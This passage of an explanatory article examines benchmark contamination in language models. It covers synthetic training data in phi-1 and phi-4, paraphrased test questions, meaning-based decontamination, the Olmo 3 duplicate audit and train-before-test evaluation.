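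The phi-4 developers also used benchmarks to help decide how much of each type of data the model would receive. They trained smaller models on different mixtures and compared them on eight public benchmarks, including MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. This puts no test questions in the training data, but the scores affect what the data contains, so this is another case of reallocation. However, the developers rejected one mixture with more synthetic data that averaged 0.8 points higher than the one they chose, because it did worse on trivia questions and they wanted a more balanced model.

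The phi-4 team also used PhiBench, an internal benchmark of mostly original questions, for many of these decisions. Original questions are less likely to have leaked into the training data. But because PhiBench guided the choice of data, it is no longer an independent check on the finished model. Phi-4's result on the November 2024 mathematics competitions is therefore more informative than its PhiBench score.

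During pretraining, phi-4 made nearly 14 passes over the main body of synthetic data, compared with about one over ordinary web text. So if a seed did bring in something close to a test question, phi-4 trained on it many times.

### The case for clear, ordered material

The designers' main argument for synthetic text is that it is easier to learn from, which is separate from any effect on tests. In text by human authors, the next token may depend on reasoning that isn't on the page. For example, a mathematician may work out a problem beforehand and open the written solution with the final answer. A model that trains on this text has to produce the answer before any of the steps. When a language model writes the solution, it predicts each token from the ones before it, so the reasoning is easier for another model to learn. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* compares this to spoonfeeding.

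The report also argues that training text should look like the output people want from the model. A fact that appears only in forum posts may be hard for a model to retrieve in a conversation, so the developers rewrite it in the style of a chatbot's answer. This is reasonable, but hard to distinguish from test preparation. Benchmark questions resemble the questions people ask chatbots, so text that prepares a model for one also prepares it for the other.

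Early evidence for the approach came from phi-1.5. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) added about 20 billion tokens of new lessons on science, daily life and common sense to phi-1's training data. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on only filtered web text and code. phi-1.5 solved 40.2% of GSM8K by writing short programs, while the web model solved under 3%. On HumanEval, phi-1.5 scored 34.1% and the web model 17.2%. But on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, phi-1.5 scored 47.6% and the web model 47.8%.

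The reason the gains were so uneven is unclear. Li and colleagues stress that creating good synthetic data requires choosing topics carefully and understanding the gaps in a model's knowledge. Lessons that target those gaps should help most in the areas where the model is weakest. Exercises that resemble GSM8K and HumanEval questions would also produce this pattern.

Two studies from 2026 help separate these explanations. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had small models rewrite web pages in 12 ways. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each version, mixed half and half with unrewritten web text, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks.

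| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Source web text only | 11.8 |
| Half rewritten as prose in the style of textbooks and Wikipedia | 11.8 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half rewritten as lists of frequent questions with answers | 14.5 |
| Half rewritten as tables, each with a question and answer | 14.8 |
| Half rewritten as maths problems with solutions | 15.3 |

Clear textbook prose was therefore no better than the web pages it came from. Other prose versions, such as summaries, scored 13 to 14. Three of the four best formats in the table contain questions and answers, as do most benchmarks.

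The maths version beat the source text on all 12 benchmarks, which suggests some general benefit, but the gains varied widely. The score rose by 1.5 points on GSM8K, the only maths test, and by 19 on SQuAD v2, a test with questions about a short passage. A maths problem and a SQuAD item have the same layout, with some facts followed by a question about them and an answer. Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking "benchmark-format alignment" for better data in general.

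The accuracy of the maths mattered surprisingly little. SmolLM2, one of the models that wrote the problems, got 43% of its equations wrong, and nearly a quarter of its maths problems contained no digits at all. Models trained on its output still did better than those trained on the output of Qwen 3, which made half as many mistakes but was much more repetitive, with three-quarters of its texts beginning with the same ten characters. phi-1's exercises may also have contained many mistakes, since Gunasekar and colleagues noticed a high error rate in GPT-3.5's work. A model is unlikely to learn much arithmetic from wrong sums, but it could still learn to follow a question through to an answer, a useful skill that nearly every benchmark rewards.

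Using a larger model to write the problems did not help either. Problems from a model with 27 billion parameters gave slightly worse results than problems from one with 1 billion. Because larger models generally memorize more, this makes it unlikely that the gains came from the problem-writing model having memorized the tests.

The other study provides better evidence for the designers, because it tests order separately from content. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rephrasing*, built a pipeline that collects documents on each of about 15,000 subjects, groups them by theme, drafts a table of contents and writes a book section by section. It produced 686,000 books, typically about 44,000 tokens long. Late in training, one copy of a model received whole books and another received the same sections as separate documents.

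The copy trained on whole books averaged 55.9 on 28 benchmarks, and the copy trained on separate sections averaged 54.9. Document length does not explain the difference, because training on sections from different books, joined at random into documents as long as the real books, also led to an average of 54.9. The whole-book and separate-section copies trained on the same sentences, so any leaked questions or familiar formats should have helped them about equally.

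A gain of one point is small, but the books made up only 8% of the training text at this stage. The larger problem is that Tao and colleagues trained each version only once, and two benchmarks, GSM8K and HumanEval+, account for 40% of the gain. Another model, Llama 3 8B, also did better with whole books than with random ones, by 0.9 points. Order seems to help, but these results give no reason to think it could have raised phi-1 from 29% to 50.6%.

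### Removing the look-alikes

Gunasekar and colleagues began with the usual contamination check. Four HumanEval questions shared a sequence of 13 words with a training exercise, in every case by coincidence. In one pair, for instance, the tasks were different but both explained the frequency of a number in the same words. The exercises were clean by this standard, even though one of them asks for the sum and the product of a list of integers, as does a HumanEval question.

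The researchers therefore used two other measures of similarity. The first uses a small code model to convert each program into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that programs with similar wording and purpose have embeddings that are close together. The second compares syntax trees, which represent a program's structure and ignore its names and comments, and gives a match rate of up to 1.

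Another HumanEval question is to find the two numbers in a list that are closest to each other. An exercise about finding the two closest holes on a line matches it at a rate of 1.0, and one about the average of the two closest numbers matches it at 0.96. At 0.9 the resemblance is already faint. For example, a question about listing all the beginnings of a word is paired at that rate with an exercise about adding to each number in a list the count of numbers after it.

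The team kept the limit for embeddings fixed and tried four match rates. For each, they removed the exercises that were too similar to a HumanEval problem and retrained phi-1 on the rest. A match rate of 0.95, the strictest definition of "too similar", removed 42,500 of the 879,500 exercises, while the loosest, 0.8, removed 354,000. For comparison, they used StarCoder with a special prompt that raises its HumanEval score from 33.6% to about 41%.

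Their results are percentages, but the numbers of problems behind them are easier to judge:

| Match rate | HumanEval problems | phi-1 solved | Retrained phi-1 solved | StarCoder solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 71 with look-alikes | 58 | 53 | 41 |
| | 93 without | 25 | 30 | 27 |
| 0.90 | 93 with look-alikes | 59 | 48 | 45 |
| | 71 without | 24 | 26 | 23 |
| 0.85 | 106 with look-alikes | 66 | 56 | 50 |
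| | 58 without | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.80 | 116 with look-alikes | 69 | 61 | 53 |
| | 48 without | 14 | 13 | 15 |

At the 0.95 threshold, phi-1's accuracy on the 71 problems with look-alikes fell from 81.7% to 74.6%, while its accuracy on the other 93 rose from 26.9% to 32.3%. It solved five fewer problems in the first group and five more in the second, so its total stayed at 83.

### Ability or preparation

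Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination, even loosely defined, does not explain phi-1's performance. The first two rows of the table partly support this conclusion, since phi-1 led StarCoder by 15 problems both before and after the removal.

The best evidence against them is also in these rows, where the original phi-1 solved 17 more problems than StarCoder among those with look-alikes and two fewer among the rest. Its whole advantage over StarCoder was on problems that resembled its exercises, as one would expect if its training had prepared it for the test.

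Part of the contrast arises because the problems with look-alikes are easier. StarCoder had not trained on these exercises, but it solved 57.7% of the problems with look-alikes and only 29.0% of the rest. This makes sense, since GPT-3.5 is most likely to set simple, common tasks, and any model is most likely to solve them. If StarCoder is a fair guide, the difference in difficulty accounts for about 29 points. phi-1's accuracy differed by 55 points between the two groups, and the retrained model's by 42. On that estimate, difficulty explains about half of phi-1's gap, and removing the look-alikes eliminated about half of the remainder.

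These calculations rest on very few problems. Suppose the five lost problems were the only ones among the 71 whose result changed. If losses and gains were equally likely, all five changes would go the same way by chance once in 16 times. A second training run on identical data would also have given slightly different answers, and the researchers report only one run for each match rate. The five gained problems are no stronger evidence, so they don't show that removing look-alikes made phi-1 better at everything else.

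The result is clearer under the looser definitions. phi-1 solved 8 to 11 fewer of the problems with look-alikes, and its total fell from 83 to between 74 and 76. When the researchers removed the most exercises, its lead over StarCoder shrank to six problems out of 164. A lead that small could easily be chance, though they describe it as large.

Phi-1 solved about 48 HumanEval problems before training on the exercises and 83 after training on all of them. With 40% of the exercises removed, including some that had almost nothing to do with HumanEval, it solved 74, keeping about three-quarters of the gain. This is the strongest argument that phi-1 learned something general, and a better one than its lead over StarCoder. The paper does not give the model's results before the exercises for each group of problems, which would have shown directly where the exercises helped.

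The true share could be higher than three-quarters, because a model trained on 40% fewer exercises gets less practice of every kind, and that may explain some of the nine lost problems. The researchers could have tested this by removing the same number of exercises at random and retraining the model, but they report no such run.

It could also be lower, because the similarity measures can miss semantic duplicates. Two programs that solve the same problem, one with a loop and the other with a built-in function, may have quite different syntax trees. If their descriptions also differ, the embeddings may not be close either, so such duplicates could have stayed in the training data. The researchers also removed only exercises. They left the GPT-3.5 textbooks and the filtered web code unchanged, and either could contain something close to a HumanEval problem.

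The 50 new problems provide a second estimate. Their writers were told to invent tasks that were unlikely to appear in real programs or as exercises. One task is to write a function that sorts two lists, joins them, squares every other number, drops the small ones and removes duplicates. The exercises raised phi-1's score on these problems from 37% to 52%, a gain of 15 points, while its HumanEval score rose by nearly 22. If GPT-4's marks were comparable with HumanEval's pass rate, about 7 points of the HumanEval gain would be inflation. Removing the most look-alikes lowered phi-1's HumanEval score by 5.5 points, a similar amount. The agreement may be a coincidence, but both estimates suggest that most of the gain was real.

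Both, however, stay within HumanEval's format, which the new problems and the remaining exercises share. Outside that format, phi-1 was fragile. It could write a three-layer neural network from a detailed specification, but failed when the same specification asked for four layers. It usually succeeded again when the researchers added a line importing the relevant software library. Its performance also dropped sharply as requests got longer, which the researchers suspect is because the exercises were mostly short. For somebody who wants a model to handle long or loosely worded requests, phi-1's score is probably inflated by more than 5 to 7 points.

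## Rephrased and equivalent test questions in training data

The phi-1 team looked for exercises that resembled a test question in meaning or structure. Most developers only delete training documents that share a run of words, often 13, with a test question. Matching words this way is fast and usually catches a question that somebody has copied onto a web page.

Searching for long runs of matching words does not catch a paraphrase. GSM8K has a question about Janet, whose ducks "lay 16 eggs per day". She eats three of the eggs, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at a farmers' market for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. In a reworded version, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day", three of them go into Janet's "morning meal", and the rest of the question is rephrased in the same way. The numbers and the answer are the same, but the two versions never share more than four words in a row.

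Searching for shorter runs of words produces false matches, because unrelated questions often share them. For example, two MMLU questions on group theory each ask whether a pair of statements is true. The mathematics differs, but both questions list the options as "True, True", "False, False" and so on, so a search for ten-word runs finds a match.

These examples come from *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), but developers still use the method. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for matching eight-word sequences and says it will miss paraphrases and translations. Spiesberger and colleagues looked up the decontamination methods for nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method the developers named compares wording. Google mentions a search by meaning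 for Gemini 2.5 but gives no details.

### Training on paraphrases

To find out how much a paraphrase could help, Yang and colleagues had a strong language model reword the questions of three benchmarks until the word search no longer matched them. They then trained Llama 2 and its programming version, CodeLlama, on the reworded questions.

| Model and benchmark | Before | Trained on reworded questions | Trained on the test itself |
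|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 | 100 |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | 100 |
| CodeLlama 13B, HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 100 |

GPT-4, a far larger model, scored 67.0 on HumanEval. Training on translated test questions also raised scores. Llama 2 13B scored 80.9 on the original English MMLU after training on a Chinese version of the test.

This was an extreme case. The models made 16 passes over the reworded MMLU test, and the researchers had kept only wordings that would escape detection. They did not hold back any questions or try a second benchmark, so the experiment cannot show whether the models learned anything except the answers. It does show that a model can pass the usual contamination check and still have a meaningless score.

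*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) isolates the effect of having seen a question. It uses 2,048 invented programming tasks, each with four plausible options. The task itself gives no clue to the right option, so a model can learn the answer only from a private record. Singh trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the records for a different half of the tasks. For every task, one copy had seen the answer and the other had not, so any advantage on leaked tasks cannot be due to those tasks being easier.

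The copies without the record scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Copies with the record scored 3.2 to 10.7 points higher, depending on the model and the kind of task. When Singh reworded the tasks, the gains were almost the same (3.2 to 10.3 points), so rewording a leaked test is not enough to make it fair. When the database layout or programming interface changed as well, the gains were 2.8 to 5.6 points. The size of the gains depends on the training settings, but accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons.

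### Searching by meaning

Yang and colleagues also proposed a better search. First, software turns each test question and each training item into an embedding and picks out the training items closest to each question. Then GPT-4 compares each of these items with the question and decides whether it is a rewording.

Neither step would work well alone. Asking GPT-4 about every pair is too expensive, because HumanEval and a set of 20,000 exercises make over three million pairs. Comparing embeddings takes little compute but requires a similarity limit, and no single limit suits every subject. Yang and colleagues found that a limit of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra but missed paraphrases in sociology, while 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions.

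They tested the methods on pairs of questions, half of them paraphrases and half random. The F1 score combines the share of paraphrases that a method finds with the share of its flagged pairs that are paraphrases, and 1 is perfect. Word matching scored 0 on paraphrases in every subject. Embeddings alone scored between 0.11 and 0.99 on English paraphrases of MMLU, and the two-step search scored at least 0.94 throughout. But random pairs are easy to reject, and in real use GPT-4 would mostly be given pairs that are similar but not the same.

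The two-step search found many reworded test questions in public datasets. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by a GPT-3.5 model, contained versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 questions, or 12.8%. One of these questions asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, which the model may well have produced by accident. Code collected from GitHub had similar matches, including 26 HumanEval questions in a sample of StarCoder's training data. StarCoder, phi-1's main rival, had therefore probably been trained on some of the test's tasks too.

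The line between a reworded question and a new one is also unclear. In one GSM8K test question, Emil is 19, and at 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In a GSM8K training question, Diane is 16, and at 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. A teacher would probably call working through such similar questions practice. Yang and colleagues suspect that a model trained on them memorises the solution pattern, but they leave open whether this is contamination.

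### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the leading models of 30 developers as of September 2024. Four developers had released their training data, and five others had published usable figures on how much theirs overlapped with tests.

Spiesberger and colleagues chose Olmo 3 because its data is public. They searched all the fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text, for duplicates of questions from four benchmarks. They define duplicates more broadly than Yang does, also counting training items that pose a more general problem or use a completely different story.

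Their search has the same two steps. For each question in MBPP and in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, they first took up to 100 candidates from each of five training datasets, all among the 0.1% closest to the question by embedding. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged each pair of question and candidate, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs Flash accepted.

The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the first judge's errors. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that were the same task or nearly the same text. It was worse at spotting harder training problems that contain the test question, missing 30.4% of these for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly labelled at most 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates.

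This method found at least one duplicate in the training data for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of CodeForces problems. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because the judge missed more duplicates than it wrongly flagged and they sampled only 1% of the pretraining text. This is convincing for MBPP, where the judge marked about 40% of the candidates as duplicates, far more than false positives could explain.

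The CodeForces figure is less certain, because real duplicates were rare there and even a very low rate of false alarms would matter. The judges confirmed 1,150 pairs. With 468 problems and up to 500 candidates for each, they may have considered 234,000 pairs, so wrongly accepting one in 200 would produce that many. A check of 190 pairs cannot rule out an error rate that low, especially as it covered only the first judge. But for 28.4% of the problems, the closest match was a duplicate, and occasional errors would not produce that.

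Spiesberger and colleagues then applied the standard decontamination methods to the duplicates they had found. The most effective, OpenAI's search for shared strings of 50 characters, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively. These figures understate what the methods can do, because the Olmo team had already filtered the data with one of them, which presumably removed many of the easy cases.

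The methods also fail because most of these duplicates are not paraphrases. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems have different statements, but the same algorithm solves both. For example, one MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second.

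A student who noticed that would deserve credit for understanding the method. Other MBPP duplicates are exercises that any programming course covers, such as picking out the even numbers in a list or finding the volume of a sphere. (The training example for the sphere, written in C, gets the volume wrong because C rounds 4/3 down to 1.) So the finding about MBPP partly reflects how elementary the test is. Any large collection of code would cover the same material, and removing every duplicate would take out much of what a beginner should learn.

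### Training on half a benchmark

Finding duplicates of test questions in training data does not show that they raise scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues tested their effect. They split three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and then tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a control benchmark.

The researchers made the duplicates differently for each benchmark. MuSR's murder mysteries come with a diagram of the clues and what they imply, so a model could write a new story around the same logic. For ZebraLogic, models reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced categories such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 reworded each task and wrote five new solutions with a comment above every line. The researchers also tried training on the most similar non-duplicate items in Olmo 3's own data.

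| Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: TrueDetective) | | | |
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| New stories, same logic | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| Similar non-duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
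| Shuffled, substituted and paraphrased | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| Similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| New wordings and solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

MuSR is the clearest case of shallow generalization, although Olmo 3's near-chance score makes TrueDetective, another set of detective stories, a weak control.

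Crediting the MuSR gain to duplicates is also misleading. The training items duplicated questions in the seen half, but for the unseen half they were just other mysteries of the same type. Since both halves improved equally, having seen a version of the question seems to have added nothing. New MuSR mysteries that duplicated no test question might have worked just as well, but the researchers do not report trying any. Their comparison with similar non-duplicates does not settle this, because Olmo 3's data contained nothing much like a MuSR mystery.

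Some of the benefit also came from the teacher. Training on the same kinds of duplicates brought accuracy to 86% when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked reasoning and to about 82% when GPT-4.1 mini wrote it.

The ZebraLogic results are weak evidence for either side. Training on paraphrases barely raised accuracy, and training on the most heavily altered puzzles lowered it by more than 8 points, perhaps because those puzzles and their worked reasoning had drifted too far from the originals. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half the test, so it had seen many of the questions counted as unseen. ARC-Challenge is also a poor control because it consists of science questions.

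MBPP is the exception to shallow generalization. After training on the new wordings and solutions, Olmo 3 improved from 55.3% to 67.0% on HumanEval, which was not part of this training. That gain was larger than its gain on either half of MBPP. With HumanEval as the audit test, the inflation formula gives no inflation. The increase is a little over twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance, but that is unlikely.

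Exact copies of MBPP had the opposite effect. They raised the score on the seen half by 17 points, did little for the unseen half and, if anything, lowered the HumanEval score. The difference may be due to the variety in five commented solutions to the same small problem, which resemble the material in a good programming textbook and may have taught Olmo 3 something about writing short functions. Alternatively, some MBPP tasks may be near-duplicates of HumanEval tasks, in which case the control was contaminated too. Comparing the two question sets would help to settle this.

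All these runs used small adapters, so the researchers trained a small set of added parameters and left the model's own fixed. Models trained this way tend to learn less and forget less than fully trained ones. Spiesberger and colleagues reply that every run had the same limitation, so comparisons between them are fair. That reply is good for the seen and unseen halves but weaker for the controls, because a fully trained model might have picked up something more general from the same data.

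### A realistic dose

Training a model only on duplicates is unrealistic. In a second experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data at a rate based on their search. For MBPP, 40% of the closest 0.1% of training items were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training items for each question.

They applied this rate to MuSR using three sets of training data. The first contained 10,000 ordinary examples. In the second, they replaced 500 of these with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions, and in the third, they replaced 500 with four exact copies of each question. They trained three models on each set for ten passes, with settings modelled on Olmo 3's official fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on the other 125 MuSR questions, which had no duplicates in the data.

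| Model | Ordinary data | With duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

The duplicates therefore added 10 to 11 points on unseen questions in all three models. For Olmo 3, more than half of that gain comes from a decline in the comparison model, which was trained on ordinary data. After five passes it scored 57.4%, slightly more than the model with duplicates at that point. It then fell to 51.0%, possibly from too many passes over a small dataset. Measured against the earlier 57.4%, the duplicates added 5 points rather than 11.

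The other two models do not have this problem. Their ordinary versions improved during training but still finished 10 to 11 points behind, so the effect is probably real. But it may not be entirely shallow, because the Qwen3 model trained on duplicates also improved modestly on TrueDetective.

The dose of duplicates was higher than "realistic" suggests. Olmo 3's data contains no natural duplicates of MuSR, and the experiment took its duplication rate from a test of elementary programming, where duplicates are unusually common. The researchers found only a few duplicates of each CodeForces problem in everything they searched. Because the experiment duplicated 125 questions, one training example in 20 was a MuSR mystery. A dataset might contain that much practice for a popular benchmark if its developers had targeted it, but it would be surprising for this to happen by accident.

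The researchers also added these duplicates deliberately, so the results show what effect duplicates can have but don't measure how natural duplicates affected Olmo 3's published scores. Measuring that would require removing the natural duplicates and retraining the model, as the phi-1 team did with its exercises. Spiesberger and colleagues describe benchmark gains as confounded rather than illusory.

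### Audits that find almost nothing

Niklaus and colleagues found hardly any contamination in their synthetic data. They searched their rewritten web pages for runs of ten words shared with any of their 12 benchmarks and found 735 matching documents per billion tokens, compared with 841 in the original pages. In the worst case, 0.057% of the rewritten documents matched. They concluded that leaked test questions did not explain their models' higher scores.

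The audit's figures suggest only that a model rewriting web pages seldom inserts memorized test questions word for word. It does happen occasionally. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which describes a synthetic science and mathematics dataset, reports 17 contaminated documents among 159.6 million. In all 17, the model that wrote the text had repeated questions from GSM8K or MMLU.

But rewriting changes the wording of a page, so a word search should find fewer matches afterwards even if every test question on it survives in substance. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their synthetic books, which they checked for shared runs of 13 words. *CHIMERA* (2026), a paper on a small synthetic reasoning dataset, instead treats near-zero word overlap as a sign that its gains are unlikely to come from contamination, but that inference no longer holds after Yang's experiment.

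The two kinds of study also count different things. Niklaus and colleagues report the share of training documents that match a test, while Spiesberger and colleagues report the share of test questions that have a match. The first share can be tiny even when the second is large. At 735 matching documents per billion tokens, the 10.5 billion tokens of rewritten text in one of Niklaus's training runs would contain about 7,700 matching documents. If each matched a different question, they would match more than 40 times as many questions as HumanEval contains. Likewise, every MBPP question had duplicates in Spiesberger's study, although the rate for any one question was only 4 in 10,000 items.

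The benchmarks also differ. The 12 in the audit mostly test general knowledge, reading and common sense, and include neither MBPP nor CodeForces. Accidental duplicates are probably much rarer in reading tests than in tests of elementary programming, because there are countless passages to ask about. Both results can therefore be correct, with few copied test questions in rewritten web pages and a great many equivalent ones in collections of programming exercises.

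Some developers now also search by meaning. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 1,535 synthetic computer tasks with that of the benchmarks they planned to use, then reviewed the closest pairs for meaning. They found no reused tasks among the pairs they reviewed for Terminal-Bench, their main benchmark. The synthetic tasks are long and specific, so accidental duplicates should be less likely than among beginners' exercises.

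*IronLLM* (2026), a report on compact models for uses such as robotics, gives the most direct evidence that duplicates may matter little. The developers used embeddings to search their fine-tuning data for duplicates, had a language model judge the closest pairs and then checked them by hand. After decontamination, scores changed only slightly on most benchmarks.

However, *IronLLM*'s developers considered only pairs with a similarity above 0.8. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried the same limit with an embedding model designed for code, it caught 0.2% of the MBPP duplicates. Similarity figures from different embedding models are not strictly comparable, but a limit that high probably misses many duplicates. They also did not count examples that were related to a test question but written independently, and most of the duplicates in Olmo 3's data may be of that kind.

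## Practice with the test format, and giving every model the same practice

Training on the test task can raise a score even if the training data contains no version of any test question. On MMLU, a model has to answer each question with the letter of one of four options. It may have learned the relevant fact from ordinary web pages and still do badly, because web pages seldom contain questions in this format. Smaller models often strongly favor option A, whatever the question. On GSM8K, the model has to produce a number, and it usually does better if it writes out the intermediate steps, since each step is then a simple calculation. A model can learn to answer with a letter or to write out its steps by practicing on entirely different questions.

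Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek raised a model's scores on tests like MMLU by more than 10 points by adding multiple-choice questions to its training data. The model's score on TriviaQA, where it has to come up with the answer itself, stayed the same. If TriviaQA were the audit test, the whole gain would count as inflation.

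Practice in the right format does not always help, though. *FineInstructions* (2026) compared methods of turning web text into synthetic training data for models with 1.8 billion parameters. Two of the methods produced multiple-choice and reading questions much like those in the MixEval benchmark, but improved MixEval scores by only 0 to 2%.

### The lead of newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wanted to know how much of the recent progress on benchmarks came from such practice. They took 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, all base models (pretrained but not fine-tuned), and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained after. Around that date, developers began to report adding instructions and answers to pretraining data, rewriting documents as questions, or choosing their data mixture by its benchmark results, as phi-4's developers later did.

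Newer models often had more computation too, which raises scores by itself. To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted this equation to the scores on each benchmark:

**accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + ε**

- r is the score from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K.
- C is the amount of computation in pretraining, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. By this measure Llama 3 8B, with 15 trillion tokens, is close to Llama 2 70B, with 2 trillion.
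- c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. Below it, the "max" keeps the effect of computation at zero.
- α is how fast accuracy rises with the logarithm of computation after that point.
- N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computation.
- ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The newer models led the older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Afterwards the gap was about half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had caught up, while the newer ones had gained little from the practice.

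The result held up in several checks. Giving newer models the best of five learning rates made almost no difference. Models trained on both English and Chinese led the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and this lead also disappeared after equal practice. Among 36 chat models, the newer ones' lead fell from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

Equal practice can therefore change which model looks best. Before practice, the Qwen 1.5 family seemed clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models, whose training data contained little that resembled a test, scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families followed much the same curve. Models moved nearly five places on average in the MMLU ranking, and one moved 16.

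### Creating the lead and removing it

Newer models might lead for reasons other than practice, such as better filtering of web text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce the lead by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice material for one pass and comparing them with the originals. In a second experiment, they changed only the format of two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag.

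| Comparison | Gap before equal practice (points) | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| **Newer and older models** | | |
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| **Older models with and without practice** | | |
| MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| **Newer and older models, options not listed** | | |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | – |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | – |
| **Newer and older models, lettered options** | | |
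| ARC-Challenge | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the gaps below 1.5 points is statistically distinguishable from zero. Practice gave the older models a slightly larger lead than the newer models had. A classifier using computation and GSM8K score could tell newer models from older ones 74% of the time, but it did hardly better than chance once the older models had been given practice.

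Researchers normally give ARC and HellaSwag without listing the answer options. Newer models had no real lead over older ones in this format, and the two groups had also done about as well as each other on MMLU when it was given this way. Listing the options with letters, as MMLU normally does, gave newer models a lead of 11 or 12 points on the same ARC and HellaSwag questions. Memorising the MMLU test would not explain this lead. Practice on other questions then removed it, which memorised answers also don't easily explain.

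The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Its practice material was 200 million tokens, slightly more than phi-1's exercises, and much of it was machine-written word problems. A model trained on 600,000 solved problems may well learn some arithmetic as well as how to set it out. The equal scores afterwards show that a short course of practice was enough for older models to catch up, but not that the newer models' advantage was only a matter of format.

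New test questions do not remove the advantage that models get from practice with the test format. Hugging Face replaced the benchmarks on its popular public leaderboard in June 2024, partly because it suspected contamination. It considered two of the new ones, GPQA and MuSR, to be clean. Newer models still led older ones by 1.4 points on GPQA and 1.5 on MuSR. When every model was given the same multiple-choice practice, those leads fell to 0.2 and zero.

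The adjustment worked less well on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the lead fell only from 3.6 points to 2.4. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, equal practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the remaining lead could be due to chance. On the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, the lead fell only from 1.6 points to 1.3. The researchers suggest that the practice problems may have been too unlike the test, but newer models may also have been slightly better at difficult mathematics.

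### Train-before-test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they followed the same steps:

1. Take training questions that are separate from the test. They used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 of these, and no more than 50,000 from any one.
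2. Set aside some questions for validation, which means checking progress during training.
3. Fine-tune each model for five passes at each of three learning rates, adjusting a small set of added parameters.
4. Keep the version that does best on the validation questions.
5. Score that version on the test questions and rank the models.

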